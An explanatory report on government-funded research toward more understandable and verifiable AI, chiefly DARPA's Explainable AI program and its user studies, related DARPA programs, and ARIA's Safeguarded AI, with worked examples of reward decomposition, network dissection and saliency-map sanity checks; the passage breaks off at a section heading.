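# Government research programs for safer AI designs

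## What are these programs, and what would they change about AI?

Several governments have funded research to build AI that is easier to understand, or to prove things about, than today's leading systems. The two main programs are Explainable AI (XAI), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2017 to 2021, and Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded since 2024. DARPA has also funded attempts to combine machine learning with formal logic.

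These programs are mission-oriented, meaning that they organise public research funding around a stated technical goal, with a deadline, milestones and someone who can redirect the work. To differing degrees, they aim to change how leading AI systems are built. Almost every leading system is a large neural network trained on vast amounts of data, and this approach is the field's current paradigm. It works very well, but even the people who build these networks understand only a little of what goes on inside them.

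### How a program runs

The US government created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and gave it no laboratories of its own. About 100 program managers spend roughly $3 billion a year on outside contracts, mostly with industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for American legislators. Other agencies have copied this arrangement, usually called the ARPA model.

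A program begins with its manager, a scientist or engineer whom the agency hires for a few years to pursue an idea. ARIA calls this person a Programme Director. At DARPA, the manager must first justify the idea by answering the eight questions of the *Heilmeier Catechism*, which a DARPA director wrote in the 1970s. The questions include what the manager is trying to do (in words free of jargon), who cares, and what the mid-term and final "exams" are. At ARIA, the Programme Director picks a promising area, collects feedback from researchers and then, according to ARIA, publishes a thesis setting out the program's objectives and approach.

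The next steps can be seen in CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), a current DARPA program to build machine learning and automated reasoning into one system. Automated reasoning software uses logical rules to draw conclusions from explicit statements. DARPA called for proposals in February 2026. Applicants could send a one-page abstract by 2 March, and full proposals were due on 17 April. DARPA (2026) expected work to start on 22 June, a little over four months after the call. XAI moved more slowly, with work beginning nine months after DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016).

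CLARA has two separately funded parts, called technical areas (TAs). Grosof (2026) explained to applicants in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* that TA1 teams invent methods for joining learning to reasoning, and TA2 gathers their software into a common library. Independent evaluators write the test problems and check the results. The first phase lasts fifteen months and the second nine, both divided into three-month steps. To pass the first phase, a team must combine at least one kind of learning with at least one kind of reasoning. Its system must back every answer with an automatic proof and make no more errors than the best existing system. Its computing time may grow polynomially, but not exponentially, with the amount of knowledge put in. The second phase adds another kind of learning, applies the same limit on computing time to training,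 and requires the system to learn from fewer examples than existing methods need. A team can receive at most $2 million, and DARPA (2026) clarified that this cap applies to each award, not to the whole program.

Those are steep demands for two years' work, but DARPA prefers ambitious goals. The Congressional Research Service reports that DARPA managers often reject projects for not being ambitious enough, and accept that this approach will produce some failures. They can also stop a project quickly and move the money elsewhere if their superiors agree. One director canceled a mechanical elephant meant for the jungles of Vietnam, calling it a "damn fool" project, before Congress could look into it.

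ARIA did something similar in November 2025, when it stopped a competition to award £18 million for machine learning research. Close to the deadline, David Dalrymple, then director of Safeguarded AI, told colleagues that he would probably pick nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed on a call, as Dalrymple recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

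Programs end even if nobody cancels them. A DARPA program typically ends when its manager leaves, according to *Commitment to Small Businesses*, an archived page for would-be contractors. Someone else then has to take up the results, whether a branch of the military, a company, or volunteers who maintain the code. Grosof's plan for CLARA assigns this to "follow-on efforts". *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis Ammann wrote as that program's new director, lists the upkeep of the program's open-source tools among the questions she has yet to settle.

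Ordinary research grants differ mainly in who chooses the work. Managers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American funder of basic research, generally inherit their programs, must send proposals to panels of outside scientists and mostly follow the panels' rankings. DARPA's managers create their own programs and may skip peer review. A grant holder typically chooses the question and reports occasionally, while ARIA requires progress updates every quarter, and a whole line of work can end if the director changes course. The ARPA model also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service records complaints that rapid turnover erases institutional memory, so that the agency pays for the same work again, and that managers recruit their successors from their own circle. The model's reputation rests on successes such as the internet, but these are weak evidence that it suits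 every problem.

### Why an end-to-end model is hard to check

Suppose a company wants a small drone to carry parcels across a city without ever entering the airspace above a hospital's helicopter pad. Engineers could write one program to estimate the drone's position, another to plan a route and a third to turn the route into motor speeds. A person could state what each program should do and test whether it does it. An end-to-end model is instead a single trained network that turns camera pixels and sensor readings into motor commands, with no human-designed steps in between.

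The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* hold adjustable numbers called weights and σ is a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. The designers choose the number and size of the layers, and training sets the weights. The drone flies in a simulator, earning points for deliveries and losing them for crossing the pad, and an algorithm nudges the weights, perhaps millions of them, in the direction that raises the score.

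After enough rounds the drone flies well, but nobody has written a rule about the hospital, and no single weight contains one. The network might have learned to avoid the pad itself, or it might equally have learned to avoid any large white letter painted on the ground, because only the pad had one in the simulator. Both versions would score the same until the drone encountered a pad with worn paint. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha trace the opacity of modern systems to the learning process, which constructs internal representations that people did not design.

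Testing catches some of these errors, but it cannot cover every input. Even a tiny greyscale image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, could in principle cover every image at once. The network's structure makes such a proof difficult. If σ turns negatives into zero, each unit in the network is either on or off, and a proof that goes case by case may face up to 2^*n* combinations for *n* units. Three hundred units, a tiny number by current standards, give more than 10^90. Cleverer methods discard most of the cases for small networks, but the drone also acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next image, so the proof must also account for the motors and the wind. Ammann concedes that directly proving that a neural controller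 keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible.

Verification also needs a specification, a precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable. A rule like "Stay out of this cylinder of air" is easy to write down, but nobody has an equivalent for a chatbot that answers medical questions from millions of people. No amount of computing power would remove this difficulty.

### Explain it, replace it or surround it

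A funder can pay researchers to explain the drone's network after it is trained, replace it with a model designed to be understandable, or surround it with components whose behaviour they can prove.

Explaining a network leaves it unchanged. Researchers might blank out patches of the camera image and record which ones alter the steering, or log thousands of flights and fit a short decision tree that imitates them. An explanation computed for a finished model like this is called post-hoc. XAI included this approach, along with work on networks that learn more explainable features and on models with more readable structure. In one of its test problems, which closely resembles the parcel drone case, an operator reviews why a simulated aircraft acted as it did, then decides which tasks to delegate to it next time. A large attraction of post-hoc explanation is that the builder gives up no performance,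 but even a good explanation does not stop the drone from flying where it shouldn't. And as Gunning and Aha acknowledge, a model inferred by experimenting on a black box is approximate. A tree that matches the network on 998 flights out of 1,000 may miss the two that cross the helicopter pad.

CLARA and DARPA's earlier Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program (ANSR) would replace the network with a different design. A smaller network might still recognise objects, but it would pass on only named facts with probabilities attached, such as a helicopter pad 60 metres ahead with probability 0.97. Written rules would then steer the drone. An engineer could read and edit the rule that made the drone turn, and follow the proof from the facts to the turn. Grosof gives a military example of such a rule, a ban on targeting anything too close to a school bus, and wants these guardrails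 inside the model.

Logic also runs into exponential growth, since giving the probability of every combination of true and false for 600 statements takes 2^600 numbers. Grosof shows that if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2^10 numbers, or about 61,000, are enough. Much of the research consists of finding structure like this without assuming away something that matters.

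The history is discouraging. Early AI systems were mostly logical and could print a trace of every inference, but Gunning and Aha recall that users found the traces insufficient and that the systems failed when faced with real-world complexity. When DARPA (2022) invited proposals for ANSR, it likewise said that symbolic methods can be assured but handle uncertainty badly. The hybrid drone's weak point is its recogniser. If the recogniser misses the pad, the drone flies over the hospital even though every later step of the proof is valid. More explainable methods may also perform worse. Gunning and Aha include a graph that shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees as close to the reverse, but they call it "notional", so it does not show measured results. Whether the trade-off is real matters a great deal, since a company will not give up much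 capability for readability.

One approach is to leave the network opaque and surround it with simple safeguards. The trained controller flies the drone while a simple monitor watches, and a simple backup can take over and brake. Ammann describes this combination, with a certificate for the behaviour of the whole system, as one possible product of Safeguarded AI. Suppose the drone's top speed is 15 metres per second, the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks ten times a second. Stopping takes *v*²/2*a* = 22.5 metres, and the drone covers at most 1.5 metres between checks. If the monitor hands over control whenever the forbidden zone is 24 metres away or less, the drone cannot enter it, whatever the network does, and proving this takes a few lines of arithmetic and no analysis of the network's millions of weights.

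The proof depends on the assumed braking figure of 5. If a tailwind halves the braking, the drone needs 45 metres to stop and ends up over the pad, even though the proof is still valid. The guarantee covers a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment, and is only as good as that description. Ammann says that as verification scales up, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, and people must audit those.

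DARPA's *CLARA* raises a further objection to add-on safeguards, calling the industry habit of tacking reasoning components onto a language model "an importantly limited way" to provide assurance. The drone example partly supports this, because the monitor keeps the drone away from the hospital but does nothing to make its other choices sensible or intelligible. Still, the monitor has one practical advantage over a hybrid design, because the company can add it without giving up the network it already has.

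### What would count as a change

Adoption means that people outside a program use its results. It has four levels, and a program can do well at one and fail at the next.

1. Papers: other researchers read the program's publications and build on them. Almost any competent program gets this far.
2. Usable tools: people with no tie to the program run its software or methods in their own work, as when a drone company installs the monitor.
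3. Use by frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A lab might inspect a model with an explanation method before release, or train it on proof problems from a public toolkit. The model remains the same kind of object.
4. A change in how frontier models are built: a lab designs or trains its main models differently, and would not have done so without the program.

The levels need not come in order, since a lab can take an idea straight from a paper. Not every program aimed for the top level. Gunning and Aha wanted to give practitioners a wider range of design options, and good tools would meet that goal. Grosof, by contrast, wants to turn the industry's paradigm "inside-out". After the change of plan, Dalrymple hoped that frontier labs would use his program's toolkit to train their models in formal reasoning. That would reach the third level, but it might never lead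 to the fourth.

One newer program, *AI Forge*, a joint effort between DARPA and the NSF, is designed to work within the current paradigm. It is meant to fund university research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models), on controlling AI systems and on making them robust to attack. The forum that selects the projects includes AI companies. Each project would receive $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a summary of the agency's request for information.

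Budgets are hard to compare because the agencies count different things. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a total for the whole program. For ANSR, Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) reproduces yearly figures from the Pentagon's budget book. These add up to $46.6 million over four years.

| Program | Agency | Years | Strategy | Official budget figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
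| XAI | DARPA | 2017–2021 | Explain trained models; some work on more readable ones | — |
| ANSR | DARPA | Call in 2022, funded from fiscal 2023 | Replace with hybrids of learning and symbolic reasoning | $46.6m, fiscal 2023–2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 (planned) | Surround AI with proved components; since the pivot, tools for AI-assisted verification | £59m |
| CLARA | DARPA | Planned for two years from June 2026 | Replace with learning built on logic | Up to $2m per award |
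| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | Announced June 2026 | Study, control and harden existing kinds of model | $750,000–$3m per project |

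## How did DARPA's Explainable AI program work, and what did it produce?

DARPA began planning XAI in 2015, three years after a neural network's breakthrough in an image-recognition contest started the deep learning boom. The agency spent a year surveying researchers, called for proposals in August 2016 and began work in May 2017. David Gunning, whose earlier DARPA program had produced the technology behind Apple's Siri, designed XAI and managed it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over for the second half. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a review by both managers, chief evaluator Eric Vorm and a DARPA contractor, acknowledges several disappointments, though the four were assessing their own work.

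XAI's explanations were meant for people who use AI rather than people who build it. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), the typical user would know the subject at hand but not machine learning. For example, an intelligence analyst might receive hundreds of video clips that a system had flagged as suspicious, and have to decide which to pursue and which were false alarms. DARPA had to test whether people did anything better with explanations, because inspecting the software would not show whether an explanation helped.

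### Three approaches and eleven teams

Gunning wanted to address the presumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability by making deep networks easier to explain and readable models more accurate. He planned for three approaches.

Deep explanation alters a neural network, or its training, so that the network learns features a person can name. It can also mean training a second network to describe the first one's decisions in words, much as existing networks wrote captions for photographs. However, nothing forces these descriptions to reflect what the first network responded to, so they may be fluent but have little to do with its decisions.

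Interpretable models have a readable structure from the start, such as an ordered list of if-then rules with a probability attached to each. Model induction fits a simpler model, such as the decision tree that imitated the drone, to a finished system's behaviour.

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and expected each to include specialists in machine learning and in human-computer interaction. The teams worked on data analytics (like the analyst's video clips), autonomy (agents that act in games or simulators), or both. Gunning and Aha describe what each team set out to do.

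| Lead organisation | Planned method | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks that give reasons along with their answers | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained model, to build a causal model of its behaviour | Both |
| UCLA | Graphs of scenes and tasks, which users can question in a dialogue | Both |
| Oregon State | Agents whose expected rewards come in named parts | Autonomy |
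| Palo Alto Research Center | A cognitive model that puts a drone controller's behaviour in human terms | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Readable agents, and tracing an action back to the training data behind it | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Highlighting the evidence in images and video behind an answer | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Matching units inside a network to concepts | Data analytics |
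| UT Dallas | Models that combine probability and logic | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Data analytics |
| Rutgers | Choosing the training examples that best convey how a model decides | Data analytics |

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

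Before the program started, DARPA expected to pay each development team between $800,000 and $2 million a year, or $8.8 million to $22 million a year for eleven teams. The early budgets fell in that range. DARPA told Congress in February 2018 that XAI had $11.1 million in fiscal 2017. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million and $18.8 million for the next two years and requests $26.1 million for fiscal 2020. The first three years cost about $47 million. If Congress granted the 2020 request in full, the total reached $73 million before any spending in the final year.

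The plan had two phases. In the first eighteen months, each team would demonstrate its system on a problem it chose. Over the next thirty months, the teams would compete on common problems set by the evaluator, then hand over their software for a public toolkit.

The evaluator's template for the first experiments called for four groups of participants. Three would use a team's new system, with full, partial, or no explanations. The fourth would use the best existing system that was not designed to explain its output. Comparing people who do and do not see the new system's explanations shows what the explanations add, while comparing the new system without explanations to the existing one shows how much performance is lost with the new design.

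The evaluators also wanted to know whether people could predict the system's behaviour, did their own task better, and trusted the system appropriately. Trust had to be appropriate because an explanation that makes people trust a bad system more is worse than no explanation.

### Splitting an agent's score into named parts

Oregon State's team worked on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that taught the parcel drone to fly. An agent trained this way typically learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If one action scores 60 and another 35, an observer can see which one the agent will take, but not why its score is higher.

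Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, made the reasons visible with a technique called reward decomposition. Other researchers had first used it to speed up learning. The designers begin by sorting the rewards into types with names, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. A separate network then learns to predict the future reward of each type *c*, and the agent adds up the predictions:

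*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ*c* *Q**c*(*s*, *a*)

During training, each network learns only from its own type of reward. Suppose the network for damage to enemy forts predicts 40 points for an attack. The attack immediately earns 21 points of that type, and the network predicts 30 more from the situation that follows. The agent multiplies predicted future points by 0.9, so the new estimate is 21 + 0.9 × 30 = 48. In the simplest version of the algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction moves a tenth of the way toward 48, from 40 to 40.8. The agent in the study played 30,000 games in training.

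Oregon State's agent had six reward types. Here is an invented choice between two targets:

| Expected future reward | Attack north-west | Attack south-east | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort damaged | +40 | +20 | +20 |
| Enemy fort destroyed | +70 | +90 | −20 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −15 | −30 | +15 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −20 | −45 | +25 |
| Town or city damaged | −5 | 0 | −5 |
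| Town or city destroyed | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Total** | **+60** | **+35** | **+25** |

The agent attacks north-west because of the friendly forts, which make that choice 40 points better. The towns make it 15 points worse, and the two targets are worth the same 110 points in enemy losses. Someone watching the game might suppose instead that the agent went for the more valuable enemy.

These bars show the numbers the agent actually adds up to make its decision, whereas a decision tree fitted from outside would only approximate it. But the designers have to choose the reward types before training, so the method does not work on a finished agent that learned from a single score. The bars also leave a good deal unexplained, because each one comes from a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at the network why it predicted −45 and not −10.

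The team used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect an output. Their software changed one property of an object on the game map, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and recorded how much each prediction changed. The more a prediction changed, the brighter the object appeared on the saliency map.

### Matching units to concepts

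Network dissection tests whether a single unit inside the network responds to something a person would recognise, such as wheels. The method needs a large set of images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects, parts, materials and colours.

A researcher runs every image through the trained image-recognition network and records one unit's activity as a coarse grid of numbers, showing where the unit responded and how strongly. The researcher keeps only the strongest responses, perhaps the top 0.5 percent, and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture, which gives patches where the unit was highly active.

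The researcher then compares these patches with the human outlines. For each concept, the score is the area the patches and outlines share, divided by the area either of them covers. Suppose a unit's patches cover 50,000 pixels across all the images, the outlined wheels cover 70,000, and the two share 30,000. The combined area is 50,000 + 70,000 − 30,000 = 90,000 pixels, so the score is 30,000 / 90,000, or 0.33. If car doors cover 200,000 pixels and share 10,000 with the patches, their score is 10,000 / 240,000, or 0.04. The researcher repeats this for every concept on the list and labels the unit "wheel" if nothing scores higher.

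The Raytheon BBN team, which included researchers from MIT, wanted to turn such labels into sentences. When units for wheels and handlebars were active, its system could answer that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

The label is only approximate. In the example, 20,000 of the unit's 50,000 active pixels are not on wheels. A unit may also respond to something that nobody outlined, in which case it gets the nearest available label or none. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise bicycles. To test that, a researcher has to switch the unit off and see whether the network gets worse at recognising bicycles in particular.

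### The 4-Towers study

Oregon State tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. Most were engineering or science students, and 97 had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games. Commercial games of this kind offer too many choices for a controlled experiment, so the team built its own, called 4-Towers. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each decision point it must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map but keeps its remaining health.

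Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned each two-hour session to one of four treatments, in which participants saw reward bars, saliency maps, both, or neither. After a 20-minute tutorial, participants worked through fourteen of the agent's decisions. For each one, they looked at the map, predicted which target the agent would attack, and then saw what it did, along with any explanation their treatment included. An explanation could therefore help only with later predictions. At the end, participants wrote descriptions of how the agent worked, which the researchers marked against a rubric.

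People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (*p* = 0.005, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 200 such studies if the explanations made no difference). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. When the team pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars outscored those who had not (*p* = 0.012). Saliency maps had a weaker effect that was not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.086).

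The marking may explain some of this. The rubric gave a quarter of the marks for each of four basic ideas, one of which was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Reward bars show scores, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned this idea had seen the bars.

Another result is harder to attribute to the rubric. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option, yet the reward bars often showed large expected losses from harming friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. The team traced this to the training algorithm. While learning, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit friendly forts, and its predictions still included the chance of more such attacks. The flaw was hard to see from the agent's behaviour, but eight participants with no training in AI noticed it, all of whom had seen the reward bars.

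The predictions were much less encouraging, with no group improving over the fourteen decisions. When the agent attacked a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing among the four quadrants. In one decision, the agent attacked an enemy fort while a tank was threatening a friend, and 77% of participants guessed wrong.

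More explanation sometimes hurt participants' performance. At three of the fourteen decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with none had the highest. The group with both also timed out 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. One participant complained that it was "confusing all around" to work out what mattered from the maps and bars.

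The explanations thus helped people describe the agent but did not reliably help them predict what it would do. Prediction matters more for the users DARPA had in mind, because an operator has to decide in advance when to rely on a system. The study also could not test the supposed trade-off between performance and explainability, since all four groups watched the same agent. The game was far simpler than the tasks an analyst or drone operator would face.

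*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how the team came to suspect that the problem was the agent itself. It had no model of how the game would unfold, so perhaps there was no coherent picture of it for people to form. The team built a new agent that predicted the results of its possible moves several steps ahead in a variant of the commercial game StarCraft II, and they showed people the resulting tree of possibilities. Eleven people who saw the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from eleven people who saw only one step. The difference may mean that the tree helped people understand the agent, but a full tree also gives people more to talk about.

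Next, the researchers borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from exercises. At each decision, participants wrote down what they thought should happen, watched what did happen, and explained why. In a controlled comparison, people who followed this procedure were significantly better at finding flaws in the agent's reasoning than people who had the same explanations but didn't follow it. If this holds more widely, programs need to invest in methods for using explanations as well as in better explanations.

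### An agent with nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics, working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, ran into a more basic difficulty. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually frank account of it.

The team wanted counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what the system would have done if something had been different. They trained an agent to play Amidar, a 1980s arcade game in which the player must cover a board while dodging enemies. The agent consistently finished all or most of the first level. It sometimes approached an enemy and turned into a side street at the last moment, which looked clever. The team hoped to explain such moves with statements like "It went west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there."

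Druce and colleagues' software produced nothing sensible. After a lot of debugging, they began to wonder whether the fault lay in the agent. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other positions. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even with no enemies on the board. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule about enemies. The researchers compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script tells him to, and who can't say what he would have done in a different scene because the script doesn't cover it.

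The team then tried other training algorithms and games, and found the same weakness to some degree in all of them. More varied training helped. They trained agents on 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game that can generate many different levels, and tested them on new ones. PPO, a standard algorithm, handled 90% of the new variants, and DQN, the algorithm behind the Amidar agent, handled 80%.

This finding matters for any attempt to explain a finished model. Most people watching the agent play would have believed that it was avoiding the enemy, which was false. The team found this out only because their method required them to intervene in the game and check. A method that only described the agent's successful runs could have led users to trust the agent.

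Even when an agent behaves consistently, it is hard to choose which explanation to give. Many different changes would have altered any given decision, and a user has time for only one or two. In a standard example from philosophy, some flowers died because the gardener did not water them, but they would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them. People ignore the Queen without thinking about it, but nobody in the program had a general way to make software ignore such irrelevant explanations.

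For its main user study, the team moved to a small custom game in StarCraft II. The player had two groups of five marines to defend a base, and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers sabotaged the AI so that it failed in about a third of the attacks. For example, it might stop shooting whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd. A player who understood this could take back control at the right time, or lure the enemies elsewhere.

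Many players started with badly mistaken ideas about the AI. They were used to commercial games, whose makers take care to make the AI behave as people expect. Some saw a few failures and dismissed the AI as terrible. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Several described the AI as scared or overwhelmed. The researchers had to walk people through the explanations, have them read each one aloud, and show them stark examples of good and bad behaviour.

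With that help, the explanations improved players' understanding of the AI and their scores. The team found no significant improvement without explanations. But the planted faults followed rules short enough to learn in an hour. An earlier, more complicated version of the game had largely failed because nobody could explain a sophisticated AI's behaviour to a non-expert in the time available. The study shows that people can use a good explanation when a simple and true one exists, though sometimes none does, as with the Amidar agent.

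### What changed along the way

The program dropped its common test problems before any other part of the plan. Gunning and colleagues recall that it soon seemed more valuable to try many approaches in many settings. That was reasonable for a young field, but it made the methods hard to compare. Oregon State's agents played strategy games while other teams' systems answered questions about photographs, so nobody could say which method explained best or how much each one reduced performance. An outsider deciding which method to adopt would have wanted that comparison.

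Vorm's group at the Naval Research Laboratory developed a scoring system for the program's experiments, which rated each team's choice of task, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. This raised the standard of the studies. The program's managers count the evidence that explanations need careful user studies among its firmest results. They also found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with experimental psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction.

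About 12,700 people took part in studies across the program. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked through experiments on their own, many on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers and students are easier to recruit than intelligence analysts, but they have less at stake and usually know less about the task, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to military users.

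The psychologists had a setback too, because the computational model of explanation that DARPA had asked them for never worked. This software was supposed to predict how well a given explanation would work, so that developers could compare many designs without recruiting people to test them. In February 2018, DARPA still planned to deliver the model in fiscal 2019 and show that it could predict the teams' results. A year later, DARPA promised to refine it through 2020. The program's managers called the model "a bridge too far" in their retrospective.

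The team delivered a descriptive model in which an explanation changes a user's mental picture of the system, that picture affects how well the user performs, and experience of the results leads to justified trust or distrust. Researchers used the model to decide what to measure at each stage, and the teams designed their studies around it, but they could not use it to predict which explanation would succeed. After four years, the managers were still calling for measures of explanation that ordinary developers could easily apply.

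DARPA described another program, Assured Autonomy, as an outgrowth of XAI. It sought safety guarantees for systems that learn, rather than explanations, using methods such as formal verification and monitoring. It received $15.7 million in fiscal 2018, nearly as much as XAI.

### Did explaining make the models better?

XAI began with the assumption that explainability reduces performance. By the end of the program, Gunning and colleagues had seen evidence that it can sometimes improve performance.

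Their reasoning goes as follows. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce a single measure of error, *L*task. A network that must also explain its answers has a second target, so training reduces a sum:

*L* = *L*task + λ*L*explanation

The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. A network that learns to recognise boats from the water around them, for example, can do well on the first term alone. Requiring it to point to the hull and the mast as well gives it extra supervision, so the shortcut no longer works and the network may learn something about boats that still holds when one is on a trailer.

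This is plausible, but the managers offer it as an intuition, without figures to support the general claim. They add that it may not be true in all cases, and that researchers still have to work out when it is. The evaluator's fourth condition, the conventional system with no explanations, was meant to measure this. But each team worked on its own problem, so the program could show only that the benefit had appeared in some cases. The gain might also come from the additional labels rather than the explanations, in which case a company could get it by buying more data. It is fair to conclude that the trade-off between explainability and performance doesn't always hold, but not that explainable models generally perform as well as others.

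The Charles River result does not provide support here, because its explanations raised the joint score of a person and an AI without changing the AI. Druce and colleagues conclude instead that a simpler, less capable AI may be a better partner than a powerful one that people cannot predict. That is a reason to accept some loss of performance where a person works alongside the system, but much less of a reason where the system works alone.

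### The toolkit

In 2016, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page promised that the program would end with a library of machine-learning and user-interface software modules that defence and commercial developers could refine and build into their own systems. The program's managers set up a public website, the XAI Toolkit, to collect the teams' code, papers, reports and lessons. They hoped it would interest anyone who had to check an AI system before using it. The toolkit could not include a single recommended method, because the managers concluded that no universal solution existed. They reasoned that a doctor needs different words to explain a diagnosis to a colleague than to a patient, and they judged software that could adjust to its audience in this way to be well beyond the state of the art.

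## What became of explainable AI methods after the program ended?

Work on the toolkit continued after the program ended. DARPA paid for one more year, in which Kitware, a software company that had taken part in XAI from the start, built the first version of what is now XAITK. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office later adopted it for JATIC, a program that supplies the US military with software for testing AI. In November 2024, Kitware announced a further $2.2 million to develop XAITK and a related toolkit that tests how well image-recognition systems perform on altered images (Kitware, 2024).

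XAITK is still in development. Anaconda's *xaitk-saliency* page lists version 0.14.2 of the main package, and a companion package was updated in January 2026. But the software is much narrower than the library DARPA had promised. The main package draws saliency maps, mostly for systems that classify images or find objects in them. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) describes the toolkit as focused on computer vision, and the toolkit offers little for checking a chatbot.

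The developers of XAITK favour black-box methods, which alter a picture and record how the system's answer changes, because testers often cannot see inside a model. These methods also avoid a problem found in some saliency maps computed from a network's internals, which turned out to depend very little on the network.

### Saliency maps of a ruined network

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. If *S*(*x*) is a network's score for "bird" given the image *x*, the map shows ∂*S*/∂*x* for each pixel, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers devised methods that produce cleaner ones. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backward through the layers but sets negative values to zero as it goes. This often produces a crisp outline of the bird, which is easy to mistake for a picture of what the network used to compute the score.

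In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until all the weights were random. They redrew the maps at each stage and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network did no better than guessing on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

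Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed when the team ruined the network's layers. GradCAM is a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of where things are in the image. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers the team had ruined, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. An engineer who used guided backpropagation on the parcel drone might see a neat outline of the helicopter pad even if the network ignored the pad.

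Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness, which made their results harder to read. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, where the zeros are black background and the others belong to a handwritten digit. If the trained network's gradients are 3, −2, 1 and −4, the map is 0, 0, 0.9 and −4. Random gradients of −5, 1, −2 and 3 give 0, 0, −1.8 and 3. Both signs have flipped, so the second map would mislead anyone studying the trained network. Yet the digit stands out in both maps, because the background is zero whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues found that their maps also kept their overall shape after randomisation, while the signs became unrelated to the originals.

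*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the tests. Its experiments used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test because its maps looked different for a random network. The original failures therefore depended partly on the images, since almost any map will pick out the bird in a photograph of a single bird.

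That makes guided backpropagation defensible on some tasks, but it is little help to a user who doesn't know which kind of task they have. The reply also points out that the correct map is usually unknown. Black-box methods avoid this particular failure because they work from the network's outputs, which would change if someone scrambled the weights. The lasting effect was to undermine the habit of judging explanations by how sensible they look.

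### How often researchers test explanations on people

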